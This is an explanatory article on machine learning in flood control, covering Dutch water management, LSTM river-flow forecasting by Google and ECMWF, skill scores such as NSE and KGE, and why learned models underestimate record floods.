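# Machine learning in flood control and water infrastructure: uses and failure modes

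## How a flood control system works and where learned models are used

Flood control keeps water from rivers, rain and the sea off land where people live and farm. It relies on structures such as dikes, pumps and storm surge barriers, and on an information service that measures the water, forecasts where it will go and warns operators when to act. Machine learning is used mainly in the information service. A learned model is fitted to past data rather than derived from physical laws. Water authorities use such models to forecast river flow and to flag damage in dikes, and researchers are testing them for controlling pumps and gates.

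The Netherlands is a good example because much of it lies below sea level and its authorities publish a lot about how they work. Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency, manages the main rivers, large lakes and coast. Regional water boards manage the smaller streams, canals and most of the dikes. Security regions, which are groups of neighbouring municipalities that handle disasters together, advise residents when a flood threatens.

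### From rain to river level

Flood control starts with weather data. For the Rhine, forecasters predict the water level at Lobith, the gauge on the German-Dutch border. *Rijkswaterstaat Water Management Centrum Nederland (WMCN) in Lelystad*, an undated page from the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine, lists their inputs as current levels from German gauges, measured rainfall, rainfall forecasts from the Dutch and German weather services, and a seven-day forecast that a centre in Karlsruhe makes for a station upstream. Regional offices then feed the Lobith forecast into their own models of the river's Dutch branches, so an error in the rain forecast can also affect the forecasts for those branches. The flood warning service starts when Lobith reaches 14 metres above the Dutch reference level and forecasters expect it to pass 15.

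River models mostly work with discharge, the volume of water passing a point each second. Rijkswaterstaat (2009) put the Rhine's mean discharge at 2,300 cubic metres per second and its peak at 13,000. Discharge alone is a poor measure of how severe a flood is for a given river, because large basins carry more water than small ones. Hydrologists therefore divide discharge by the area that drains to the point. The result, called specific discharge, is expressed in millimetres per day, the same unit as rainfall.

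A stream that drains 50 square kilometres at a specific discharge of 60 mm per day carries about 35 cubic metres per second, because 0.06 metres of water over 50 million square metres is 3 million cubic metres, spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day. The Rhine drains 185,000 square kilometres, so the peak of 13,000 cubic metres per second is a specific discharge of only about 6 mm per day. Small streams can reach far higher specific discharges because one storm can soak the whole of a small basin but seldom the whole of a large one.

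Small basins also leave less time. Lead time is how far ahead forecasters issue a forecast; a nowcast, which estimates the present state, has a lead time of zero. The ICPR's *Flood forecasting and announcement* gives lead times from a few minutes for mountain torrents to several days in the Rhine delta. In July 2025 a river near Kerrville, Texas, rose 26 feet (8 metres) in 45 minutes, and the flood killed more than 130 people. *From Mapping to Prediction* (Graham and Speranza, 2026), a post on the blog of the mapping company Esri, describes a forecast a year later that half of the Texan town of D'Hanis would be under water by dark. The forecast came early enough for sheriffs to go from door to door. Forecasts with longer lead times are less certain. Much of the water that will pass Lobith tomorrow is already in the river upstream, where gauges can measure it, but a forecast for next week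 depends on rain that has not yet fallen.

### Process-based, learned and hybrid models

A river model uses the rain forecast to predict the river level. Learned models have been adopted mainly for this step.

A process-based model calculates the movement of water from physical or conceptual equations, and hydrologists adjust some of its parameters until the results match measurements. One example is SOBEK, which computes flow and water levels in Dutch rivers and canals. Löffler (2025), in *AI aan zet in het waterbeheer*, an introduction for the water boards' research foundation STOWA, says such models are transparent and give the same outputs for the same inputs. Their drawback is computing time, which matters most in an emergency, when operators need answers quickly.

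The Dutch province of Limburg uses a simple learned model to forecast the flow of the Roer, a river that enters the province from Germany. Spillways along one stretch change the flood wave in a way that is hard to express in equations, so the Limburg water board uses a linear regression. It predicts hourly discharge up to 24 hours ahead as a weighted sum of about 500 quantities derived from measured upstream flow, past and expected rain, and evaporation, with weights learned from past data. According to *Discharge forecast model Roer*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the model dates from January 2020, and an expert interprets its output and decides what to do. Many newer forecasting models use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a time series step by step and keeps an internal memory. The one in *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) uses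 the past 365 days of weather and water data to predict the next day's flow.

A hybrid model keeps the process-based calculation but uses a learned model for some of its parameters or components. In Löffler's description, physical formulas calculate the discharge, and a learned component uses live data, such as radar rainfall, to correct the result based on how earlier forecasts went wrong under similar conditions. A learned component can also set a parameter within the physical calculation, such as how much water the soil can hold before runoff begins.

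The field labels its models loosely. The Limburg water board also forecasts 13 measurement points on smaller streams with GR4H, running it on three different weather forecasts to get three predictions per point. GR4H is a process-based model by the definitions above, because it passes rain through a few conceptual stores of water and only its four parameters are fitted. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, *Data-driven Expectations drainage streams*, nevertheless lists it as a four-parameter data-driven model.

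Flood forecasters used fitted models before the present interest in machine learning. Until January 1999, Rijkswaterstaat forecast water levels on the Rhine at Lobith, including floods, with a statistical model based on multiple linear regression. It then adopted a process-based model for floods and kept a statistical one for low and average levels. Learned models are thus partly a return to an approach that one large agency had stopped relying on for its most important forecasts, though they use far more data and are far more flexible.

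Speed is one reason to use learned models. A hydraulic model that maps where water will spread through a town can be too slow to run for every forecast update, so researchers train faster models, called surrogates, on its simulations. *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP for rapid pluvial-fluvial flood forecasting* (2026) does this for the Italian city of Forlì, using only rain and river gauges as live inputs and 50 parallel runs to express uncertainty. A surrogate inherits the hydraulic model's errors. Heavy computing demands have also drawn interest away from process-based simulation at the global scale. *AIFL* (2026), which presents a worldwide LSTM forecaster, points out that developers usually train such models on reconstructions of past weather, but models in service must run on weather forecasts, which have their own errors.

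### Dikes

Whether a forecast water level endangers the people behind a dike depends on the dike's condition, which the water manager has to judge. A dike holds as long as its strength exceeds the load on it. It can fail, for instance, when water flows over it or when groundwater pressure makes its inner slope slide. Hollands Noorderkwartier (HHNK), the water board north of Amsterdam, manages about 1,500 kilometres of dikes. HHNK's *How do we keep our dikes safe?* explains that about 400 monitoring wells inside the dikes measure the groundwater level continuously and transmit it automatically. Engineers combine these readings with soil tests to calculate how stable each stretch is.

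At this step, a learned model can alert staff to possible damage. HHNK flies drones over its dikes and runs the images through an algorithm that looks for cracks in the grass cover. Staff trained it on about 2,700 cracks that they had marked by hand. According to the Algorithm Register, an experienced inspector checks everything the algorithm labels as a crack, and inspectors still visit all flood defences periodically because the algorithm may miss cracks. Learned models can also forecast conditions inside a dike. In *De grondwaterstand in dijken voorspellen met machine learning*, van Eerden, Baratchi and colleagues (2026) try to predict groundwater levels three days ahead from past readings, rainfall and evaporation. They describe the work as a basis for pilots, not a finished operational system.

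### Pumps, gates and the control room

A polder is land below the surrounding water level, so it needs pumps to drain. Small stations lift the water into storage canals, and larger ones move it on to a river or the sea. Weirs hold water back, and inlets let fresh water in during dry spells. The water board's governors set the target level for each area, and machines usually maintain it. In the northern Dutch region covered by Noorderzijlvest's *Water levels and water level regulation plans*, sensors record the level every 15 minutes, and in the largest and most important areas an on-site computer runs the pumping station or weir without an operator.

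That computer is operational technology, the general name for the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, gates and valves. An error in a pump controller can move water directly, whereas an error in an office spreadsheet misinforms a person, who may still notice it.

When heavy rain is forecast, operators can pump water out in advance to make room for it. In Delfland, the area between Rotterdam and The Hague, a decision support system plans this pumping and runs the canal pumps automatically. It aims to keep the canals about 0.43 metres below the Dutch reference level. To do this, it needs an estimate of how much water the polders will discharge, which comes from a simplified SOBEK model. *Prediction of Discharges from Polders to 'Boezem' Canals* (van Marrewijk, 2023) studied whether an LSTM or a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, could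 supply that estimate instead. Either model would only make forecasts, but these would feed straight into automatic control without an expert reading them first, as happens on the Roer, so a bad forecast would be more likely to affect the pumping.

A learned model can also be the controller. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, normally in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. Löffler finds that its use is spreading at Dutch sewage treatment plants but is still limited in other water management tasks.

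Forecasts, alarms and pump readings come together in control rooms. The Dutch national water forecasting systems run around the clock and look from two days to six months ahead, using models that cover an area from Iceland to Switzerland. Rijkswaterstaat's plan for 2025 to 2035, available through the government information service IPLO (2026), would merge five separate forecasting systems and make it easier to add new kinds of model, including AI models. The plan allows only models that are demonstrably maintained and requires staff to check the quality of their output before and during use.

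People make the large decisions. Rijkswaterstaat closes the storm surge barriers if necessary. In a flood, according to the Dutch public information site Overstroomik.nl, the national water centre and the weather service estimate water levels, the water manager assesses the defences, and the security regions set out the options for evacuation. All of them depend on instruments that a flood can submerge. During the Limburg floods of 2021, the Roer model stopped working when several gauging stations went under water, which its makers had not foreseen. It now falls back on data from neighbouring stations.

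### Return periods and the training range

Engineers describe the rarity of a flood by its return period, the average interval between floods of at least that size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of at least one in 30 years is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, from the US Geological Survey, applies this figure to a house on the floodplain over a 30-year mortgage. The actual intervals between floods are irregular. In 98 years of records for the Embarras River in Illinois, the gap between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years.

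The size of a 100-year flood is an estimate. Hydrologists take the highest flow of each year on record, fit a probability distribution to those values and read off the flow that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS gives a 90% range of about 1,040 to 1,600 cubic metres per second for that flood.

The same shortage of large floods affects any model fitted to data. A model's training range is the span of conditions in the data it learned from. Thirty years of daily measurements cover almost 11,000 days, but nearly three such records in four will contain no 100-year flood, and a record that does contain one may have only a few days of it. In the Noordoostpolder, the pumps could remove 15 mm of water a day but needed to remove no more than 3 mm almost 90% of the time between 1945 and 2006, according to Flevolands Geheugen's *Optimisation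 of discharge pumping of polders*. When a model is trained to keep its average error low over such a record, accuracy on ordinary days reduces that error most. Van Eerden and colleagues give this as the reason standard models often underestimate peaks in dike groundwater.

Very large floods may also behave differently from smaller ones. Once a river tops its banks or reaches a spillway, part of the water takes another route, and a model trained only on lower flows has no examples of this. Training on records from many rivers helps, since one basin may have had a larger flood than another; the LSTM in *Fine Flood Forecasts* was trained on data from 6,375 basins. It helps less when construction, new river works or a changing climate alters the basin, because the old measurements no longer fully describe the river.

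Process-based models have the same problem, since hydrologists also calibrate them on past floods, and a parameter that suits moderate floods may be wrong for an extreme one. But their equations normally conserve water, so rain has to be stored, evaporate or flow away, however large the storm. A standard LSTM has no such constraint unless its designers build one in.

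## Forecasting river flow with recurrent neural networks

A river's flow depends partly on weather from months earlier. Heavy rain may barely raise a river when the ground is dry in September, but the same rain can flood a town when the ground is soaked in February, and snow may lie on a mountain all winter before it melts into the river. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network, the recurrent neural network that river forecasters usually choose, accounts for this by carrying a memory of past conditions forward from day to day. Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) have each built an LSTM model that covers the whole world.

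### One forecast, step by step

Google's model, now in its second version, produces the river forecasts on Flood Hub, the company's public flood site. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, an April 2026 preprint by Cohen, Amira and colleagues, describes its inputs. For each river basin, the model takes daily weather, such as rain, temperature and sunlight, for the past 365 days, and weather forecasts for the next seven. It also takes 92 fixed attributes of the basin, including mean elevation, soil texture, forest cover and reservoir volume. These attributes let a single model forecast flow in both desert and alpine basins.

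A small network first turns the day's weather and the attributes into a short list of numbers, xₜ, where t is the day. The LSTM keeps two longer lists, each with 512 numbers in Google's model. The cell state cₜ is the memory, and the hidden state hₜ is the part of the memory that the LSTM outputs. For each day, the LSTM updates both lists with the same six equations.

| Equation | What it does |
|---|---|
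| fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | The forget gate sets how much of each stored number to keep, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). |
| iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | The input gate sets how much new information to let in, also from 0 to 1. |
| gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | This is the new information itself, between −1 and 1. |
| cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | The new memory is what remains of the old one plus what the input gate admits. |
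| oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | The output gate sets how much of the memory counts towards today's flow. |
| hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | The hidden state is the memory, squeezed to between −1 and 1 and filtered by the output gate. |

Training sets the weights W, U and b, which are the same for every day and every basin. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. Each gate depends on yesterday's hidden state as well as today's weather, so the same rainfall can have a different effect after a wet month than after a dry one.

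Suppose one number in the memory has come to track snow and stands at 1.5. On a snowy day the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate 0.4 and the new information 0.5, so the number becomes 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.625. The output gate is almost shut, at 0.1, so the output is only 0.1 × tanh(1.625) ≈ 0.09 and the predicted flow barely changes. In a thaw the temperature in xₜ rises and the gates shift. With a forget gate of 0.7, an input gate of 0 and an output gate of 0.9, the stored number drops to about 1.14 while the output rises to about 0.73. Engineers do not assign a number to track snow, but Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs learned from rainfall and flow records how snow builds up and melts.

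After the LSTM has processed 365 days of past weather, its memory reflects the state of the basin. It then runs through the seven forecast days, and a final layer converts each day's hidden state into that day's average flow. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the flow a plain LSTM can predict has a ceiling, which a record flood may exceed.

Training adjusts the weights to fit the predictions to the measured flows. ECMWF's model, AIFL, is trained to minimise the squared error divided by each basin's flow variance (plus a small constant), so that rivers with large swings do not dominate the training. Google's model predicts a probability distribution for each day's flow and is trained to make the measured flows likely. To score the model, Google's team uses only the mean of each distribution.

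### Nash-Sutcliffe and Kling-Gupta efficiency

Hydrologists most often judge such a forecast by its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(sₜ − mₜ)² / Σ(mₜ − m̄)²

Here sₜ is the predicted flow on day t, mₜ the measured flow and m̄ the average measured flow. The top of the fraction is the model's total squared error, and the bottom is the total squared error from predicting the average every day. A perfect model scores 1, predicting the average scores 0, and a model worse than that scores below 0, with no lower limit.

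For example, a small flood might have measured flows of 2, 2, 10, 4 and 2 mm per day over five days. The average is 4, and the squared deviations from it, which form the denominator of the NSE, sum to 48. A model that gets every day right except the peak, which it underestimates by 30% (7 instead of 10), has a squared error of 9 and a high NSE of 0.81. A model that predicts the right peak a day late, swapping the third and fourth days, has a squared error of 72 and an NSE of −0.5.

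The Kling-Gupta efficiency separates the kinds of error:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²]

The correlation r measures whether the predicted flow rises and falls at the right times. The bias ratio β is the average predicted flow divided by the average measured flow. The variability ratio γ compares how much the two series vary relative to their averages. It is the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the predicted flow, divided by that of the measured flow. All three are 1 for a perfect forecast. This definition of γ is used in the modified form of the score, KGE′, while the original KGE compares the standard deviations directly.

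The model with the low peak has r = 0.99, β = 0.85 and γ = 0.74, which give a KGE′ of 0.70. Its high r reflects good timing, and its low γ shows that its predicted flow varies too little. The late model has perfect β and γ but an r of only 0.25, so its KGE′ is 0.25. A score of 0 means different things on the two scales. By the formula, predicting the average gives a KGE of about −0.41 if its correlation is taken as zero, although Cohen and colleagues equate that prediction with a KGE of 0.

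Both the Google and ECMWF teams report medians across basins, so half of the basins score lower than the figures below.

### Google's version 2

Version 2 can draw on four weather products. HRES is ECMWF's physics-based forecast, and GraphCast is an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. The other two, NASA's satellite-based IMERG estimate and a US agency's analysis of rain gauges, cover only past rainfall. Having several sources helps because their errors differ, but any of them may arrive late or not at all.

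A network that joins all its inputs into one long list cannot run if an item is missing. Version 2 therefore gives each product its own small network, which converts that product's data and the basin attributes into a list of 20 numbers in a common format. The model averages these lists item by item and leaves out any product with missing data. If the satellite feed fails, the model averages three lists instead of four. During training the team also deleted inputs at random, with a probability of 0.1, so that the weights would suit incomplete data. Loike, Nearing and Cohen (2026), in *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources*, say that this keeps the model running through weather data outages. The published scores do not show how much accuracy the model loses during an outage.

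The new design also removes a fault in version 1, which used one LSTM for past weather and another for the forecast days. A small network converted the first LSTM's memory into a starting memory for the second, but sometimes the result lay outside the second LSTM's normal operating range. The second LSTM then drifted back to its usual range over the first few forecast days instead of responding to rain, and the predicted flow jumped at the start of the forecast. A forecaster could mistake this jump for a real change in the river. Version 2 has no such handover because its two stacked LSTMs both run through the entire period, past and forecast.

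Cohen and colleagues tested both versions on 1,223 basins (their methods section counts 1,222) from 2016 to 2023. For each test year, they trained a separate model without data from that year or the years immediately before and after it, because each forecast uses a year of earlier weather. The training data for the gauged test included flow records from the same rivers in other years, while the data for the ungauged test included no flow records from those rivers.

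In gauged basins, the median NSE was 0.83 for a nowcast and 0.64 seven days ahead. Without local flow records, the seven-day score was 0.48, against 0.37 for version 1. Both versions scored well above two process-based global systems, GloFAS (the flood service of the EU's Copernicus programme) and GEOGLOWS (which routes ECMWF's runoff forecasts through a river network). Both versions did best in wet, snowy and well-vegetated basins, where soil and snow smooth out each storm's effect. In dry basins, flow rises and falls fast, and forecast accuracy depends mostly on the rain data.

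The main reported result is a gain of six days in gauged basins and one day in ungauged ones. The team compared version 2's forecast at each lead time with version 1's nowcast, or estimate of the current day's flow, using a paired test of whether one set of scores tends to be lower than the other. In gauged basins, version 2's forecasts up to six days ahead were not significantly worse than the nowcast, so its six-day forecast fits measured flow about as well as version 1's estimate for today. Because version 1 also issued forecasts, this does not mean people get six more days of warning than before. Loike and colleagues compare forecasts with forecasts and find that the new model at seven days matches its predecessor at five, a gain of two days.

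Much of the improvement comes from better weather forecasts. When Cohen and colleagues ran version 2 without GraphCast's forecasts, its seven-day median NSE in gauged basins fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Without GraphCast, the new design and larger training set beat version 1 in gauged basins but not in ungauged ones. Adding GraphCast improved results in both, and more so at longer lead times. Results in ungauged basins matter most for a global service, because many of the places it covers have no flow records.

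In the public discussion of the preprint *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, welcomed the release of the code but questioned what the comparison between the two model versions can show. The model design, the weather inputs and the number of training gauges, which rose from 5,680 to 15,923, all changed at once. The ungauged tests held out different sets of basins for the two versions, and the preprint does not report how much effort went into tuning each version. Konold and Schulz also note that version 2 uses no live flow measurements, although the six-day gain applies to gauged rivers, where such data often exist and have improved LSTM forecasts in earlier work.

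The two reviewers also object that NSE and KGE over all days do not measure how well a system forecasts floods, and that daily averages can hide a short peak on a small stream. One of them, Dai Yamazaki, asked whether some basins had been ungauged for version 1 but gauged for version 2, in which case some of the gain credited to the new design would come from extra data. Google had not replied in the discussion as of 3 November 2026. The reviewers do not dispute that version 2 predicts daily flow better than version 1, but they question the reasons for the gain and whether it carries over to floods.

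### ECMWF's AIFL

ECMWF has long provided the computing behind GloFAS, and it built AIFL as a simple learned counterpart. *AIFL* describes a single LSTM layer that uses five weather variables from one source and 203 fixed attributes to predict specific discharge for ten days. The model uses a 180-day window, which includes the ten forecast days, because a one-year window barely improved accuracy and made training much slower.

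The team started from 22,371 river gauges in Caravan, a public collection of flow records. Some gauges are so close together that they measure nearly the same basin, and a model trained on one and tested on the other would appear more accurate than it is. If their records conflict, a model trained on both can only learn a compromise that fits neither. After removing duplicates, conflicting pairs and implausible records, the team kept 18,588 basins.

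The team first trained the model on ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1980 to 2019 across all 18,588 basins. They then continued training at a lower learning rate on ECMWF forecasts for 2016 to 2019, in the 2,010 basins with flow records for those years. The two-stage model reached a median KGE′ of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a model trained on forecasts alone and 0.604 for one trained on a random mixture of reconstructed and forecast weather. Three complete reruns with different random starting weights scored between 0.660 and 0.674, so the advantage over forecasts alone is small but larger than the variation between runs.

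On 2,003 basins from January 2021 to September 2024, AIFL had a median NSE of 0.53 and a median KGE′ of 0.66. Its correlation was 0.81 and its bias ratio 1.00, so in the typical basin it got the total volume of water right. GloFAS has a median KGE′ of 0.70 at its own calibrated stations, but using reconstructed weather.

### Why the two scores are not comparable

Google's 0.83 and ECMWF's 0.53 come from different tests.

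| | Google version 2 | AIFL |
|---|---|---|
| Test basins | 1,223 | 2,003 |
| Test years | 2016–2023 | 2021–2024 |
| Weather sources | up to four, including satellite and gauge rainfall | one |
| Weather used for the headline score | past data and forecasts at their real lead times | one-day-ahead forecasts for every day |
| Median NSE, gauged basins | 0.83 (nowcast), 0.64 (seven days ahead) | 0.53 |

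The choice of basins alone can change a median NSE a lot. In a river that is dry most of the year, a small error in average flow can push NSE far below zero. AIFL's weakest results come mainly from such rivers.

Differences in lead time make the comparison even harder. AIFL predicts ten days of flow, but in the main test the weather for each day came from a forecast issued only one day earlier. The score of 0.53 therefore describes AIFL with the best weather data it would get in operation. When the ECMWF team gave the same model weather forecasts with longer lead times, the median KGE′ fell from 0.663 to 0.215 at ten days, and the median NSE dropped below zero beyond five days. Almost all the loss was in correlation. Google's seven-day score of 0.64 is much higher, but Google trained its model on forecasts at several lead times, while AIFL was trained only on one-day-ahead forecasts.

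ECMWF made a fairer comparison with Google's earlier model for 2021 to 2024, using 1,218 gauges that both teams had covered. The median NSE was 0.624 for Google's model and 0.518 for AIFL. The gap in KGE′ was smaller, at 0.678 against 0.636. AIFL did better at 43% of the gauges overall and at 55% of those with basins under 1,000 square kilometres. The ECMWF team attributes Google's lead to the model's several sources of rainfall data and its training on a probability distribution.

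### Reconstructed weather and real forecasts

ERA5-Land and similar reconstructions are good training data because they cover decades without gaps, but they differ systematically from the forecasts a model uses in operation. An LSTM trained on ERA5-Land learns how much flow follows a given amount of rain as recorded in that dataset. If the forecast system tends to produce more rain for the same storm, the predicted flow will be consistently too high, even when the forecast gets the storm's location and day right.

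ECMWF measured the rainfall mismatch as the average amount by which values in one dataset would have to shift to match the other. In the median basin, the difference was 4.5% of average wet-day rainfall. In the worst tenth of basins it was above 12%, and the largest was 64%. The datasets agreed most closely in North America and Europe and least in Africa and South America. The regions with the largest differences thus include some where people may depend most on a global model because they lack a local one.

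The second training stage greatly improved forecasts for some basins and made others worse. On the Hokitika River in New Zealand, the model had predicted too much water between floods, and the extra training corrected this. Across the test basins, mean NSE rose from −11.40 to −3.26 because the worst failures shrank. The typical basin did not improve, with a median change in NSE of −0.032, and KGE′ fell by more than 0.1 in 23% of basins. Extra training could worsen a forecast that was already good, so its effect needs to be checked for each river.

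Google's training data has the same mismatch. Its archive of HRES forecasts begins around 2012 and its GraphCast archive around 2016, while its flow records go back to 1980. Cohen and colleagues filled the earlier years with ERA5-Land, reasoning that HRES shares its physics and GraphCast was trained on closely related data. Konold and Schulz, and the reviewer Wenzhong Li, object that the preprint does not test this assumption. In a study they cite, Konold and colleagues compared ERA5-Land with HRES in 451 basins and found differences large enough to reduce a model's skill substantially. Both comments propose comparing the products for the years when they overlap.

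Better training cannot make a river model predict a flood when the weather forecast it uses misses the storm. In January 2024, a flood during Storm Henk reached about 57 cubic metres per second at Straimont in Belgium. The river drains 182 square kilometres there, so the specific discharge was about 27 mm per day. AIFL forecast a clear flood six days ahead, with a peak of around 50 cubic metres per second. Its forecast of 27 December, a week before the peak, missed the flood because that day's weather forecast had hardly any rain over the basin at first and far too little in total.

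### AI weather forecasts and lower peaks

GraphCast gave version 2 its largest gain, but it also made the predicted flows vary less. When Cohen and colleagues split the KGE into its parts, they found that GraphCast raised the correlation and lowered the variability ratio, increasingly so at longer lead times. The flows probably vary less because developers usually train AI weather models to minimise the average squared error.

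Suppose a storm will drop 80 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring valleys, each equally likely. For either valley, a forecast of 80 mm has an expected squared error of 3,200, because it is exactly right half the time and off by 80 mm the other half. A forecast of 40 mm is always off by 40 mm, so its squared error is 1,600. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict 40 mm for both valleys, although neither will get that amount. Longer-range forecasts spread the rain more widely because the storm's position is less certain.

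Smoothed rainfall forecasts cause proportionally larger errors in river flow. If a storm drops 80 mm of rain on one of two valleys, a smoothed forecast might predict 40 mm in each. If the soil in each valley can absorb the first 30 mm, 50 mm of water reaches one river, while the forecast implies only 10 mm in each. A river model trained on smoothed forecasts can learn to scale them up on average, but it cannot recover which valley the storm will hit.

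Konold and Schulz argue that version 2 must therefore systematically underestimate peaks at the lead times where it improves most on version 1. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect on peaks in this system, and Google's preprint discusses the smoothing only for daily flow in general. Konold and Schulz ask for peak errors by lead time, with and without GraphCast, and Google has released much of the data needed to calculate them. Better correlation is still valuable, because a warning that arrives on the right day is useful even if the predicted peak is too low. The five-day example above shows how a model can trade peak height for timing without the loss being noticed, because NSE penalized the late peak much more than the low one.

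Version 2 predicts a distribution, whose upper end may include the high flows that the mean misses. Konold and Schulz point out that the preprint does not check how often measured flows exceed the upper part of the predicted range. Forecasters deciding on an evacuation would need that frequency as much as the mean.

### A city pilot and use by national services

A daily global model is poorly suited to a city stream that floods within hours. In November 2026, Dublin City Council and the infrastructure company EMR presented a pilot that predicts major floods from local data. According to South East Radio's *AI Flood Prediction Project Could Be Rolled Out Nationwide*, the pilot uses ten years of records and combines river levels, rainfall and forecasts from Met Éireann, the Irish weather service, to warn council staff and homeowners. *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in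 Dublin City* (Costa, 2026) gives the warning time as 13 to 21 hours.

Dublin City Council already had many of the instruments. Its *Flood Forecast/Warning* lists a network of level gauges, rain gauges, cameras and weather stations that monitors rivers, rain, tides and waste water. National warnings, by contrast, cover large areas. Neighbouring South Dublin County Council describes the national service as issuing alerts for large river catchments. In early December Met Éireann launched colour-coded maps of possible flood levels over the next three days. The Irish Times' *New flood forecast service launched by Met Éireann* (2026) reports that these maps cover counties and coastal areas.

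Ireland's environment minister, Darragh O'Brien, called the pilot promising, and other parts of the country may adopt it. South East Radio's report doesn't include the type of model or an accuracy score. Ten years is a short record for predicting major floods, because it has only about a 10% chance of containing a 100-year flood at any one gauge. A single city also cannot pool data from thousands of rivers as Google does.

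Google also forecasts floods in cities. In *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) announced predictions of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, from a model trained with the help of news data. News reports can stand in for gauges in streets that have none, but they may miss floods that journalists didn't notice.

NASA (2026) describes TACLS, a system that combines data from continuously operating satellite networks with machine learning models to help meteorologists at the US National Weather Service forecast flash floods, rather than river flow, more efficiently. NASA also reported in August that machine-learning river forecasts supported by its data were informing decisions about water, power and public safety in Washington state. ECMWF, whose forecasts many national services use, says in its August 2026 post about the model, also titled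 *AIFL*, that it is exploring how machine learning can complement the process-based models behind its European and global flood services.

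## Why learned models underestimate record floods

Every number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, however much rain falls on the basin. The usual final layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum as the predicted flow for the day. Once training has fixed the weights, this sum has a maximum that the model's predictions cannot exceed.

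### The output ceiling

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, give the limit for a model with n hidden numbers, final weights W₁ to Wₙ and a constant b:

ceiling = b + |W₁| + |W₂| + … + |Wₙ|

The formula uses absolute values because a hidden number with a negative weight adds the most to the flow when it is −1. Modellers usually subtract the mean from the flow records and divide by the standard deviation before training, so they have to reverse that step to get the ceiling in millimetres per day.

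A hypothetical model with three hidden numbers, each confined between −1 and 1, final weights of 0.9, −0.6 and 1.5, and a constant of 0.2 can output at most 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 3.2. If the training flows had a mean of 1.5 mm per day and a standard deviation of 3.5, that corresponds to 1.5 + 3.2 × 3.5 = 12.7 mm per day. The model reaches this value only if the first and third hidden numbers are 1 and the second is −1 on the same day. With more ordinary values of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.7, it predicts about 9.0 mm per day. A different final layer changes the formula, but any continuous function of the hidden numbers still has an upper bound.

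The ceiling depends on which rivers are in the training data, because training sets the weights. Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM on 531 US basins together and another 531 on one basin each, then compared the ceilings with the flows measured in ten other years. Of roughly 1.9 million daily flows, 10 exceeded the joint model's ceiling and more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin models. A few wet, steep basins in the training data push up the final weights, which raises the ceiling for every other basin in the model.

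Much of the research does not use the advantage of training on many catchments. Of 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed, 122 trained their models on individual catchments. Hydrologists are used to working that way because process-based models do better when calibrated river by river. Any LSTM trained only on the ten years of local records in Dublin's flood pilot would have the same weakness.

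### Artificial storms in 196 Swiss catchments

A model's predictions can also stay well below its ceiling. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden units, on ten years of daily records from 196 Swiss catchments. The ensemble did well by the usual standard, with a median NSE of 0.84 in later years, against 0.50 for PREVAH, an established process-based model.

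The five models had an average ceiling of 73 mm per day. The largest flow in their training data was 183 mm per day, from August 2005, when torrential rain flooded the Chli Schliere, a stream in central Switzerland. Flows exceeded the ceiling on 66 days in the training data. Training ran through the full record 20 times, but the models still could not reproduce the flows on those days. The models thus underestimated floods inside their training range as well as beyond it.

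To test larger storms, the team used design storms, the statistically estimated rainfall amounts that engineers use to size infrastructure. The Swiss weather service publishes them for its stations, and 25 of the catchments had a station inside or within 2.5 kilometres. The team picked 201 very wet days in those catchments and replaced the recorded rain, between 34 and 139 mm, with the amount expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. They put the rain on one day or spread it evenly over three or five days, and left all other weather inputs as recorded.

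The same storms were run through a hybrid model in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 parallel copies of HBV. HBV is a conceptual model that passes rain through a series of stores representing snow, soil and groundwater.

The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm per day, after 304 mm of rain in one day at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland. When Baste and colleagues then tried 1,000 mm of rain a day for three and five days, the predicted flow still never exceeded 60 mm per day. For comparison, Switzerland's highest recorded precipitation total for a whole year is 4,173 mm.

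| Change from the 50-year to the 300-year storm (one day) | Rain | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three storms with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| Storm with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the three strongest cases, the LSTM's peak flow per millimetre of rain fell by about a quarter as the storm grew. Hydrologists expect it to rise, because larger storms saturate more of the catchment and a larger share of each further millimetre runs off. The hybrid's peak flow grew nearly in proportion to rainfall, which is closer to that expectation but may still be too weak a response.

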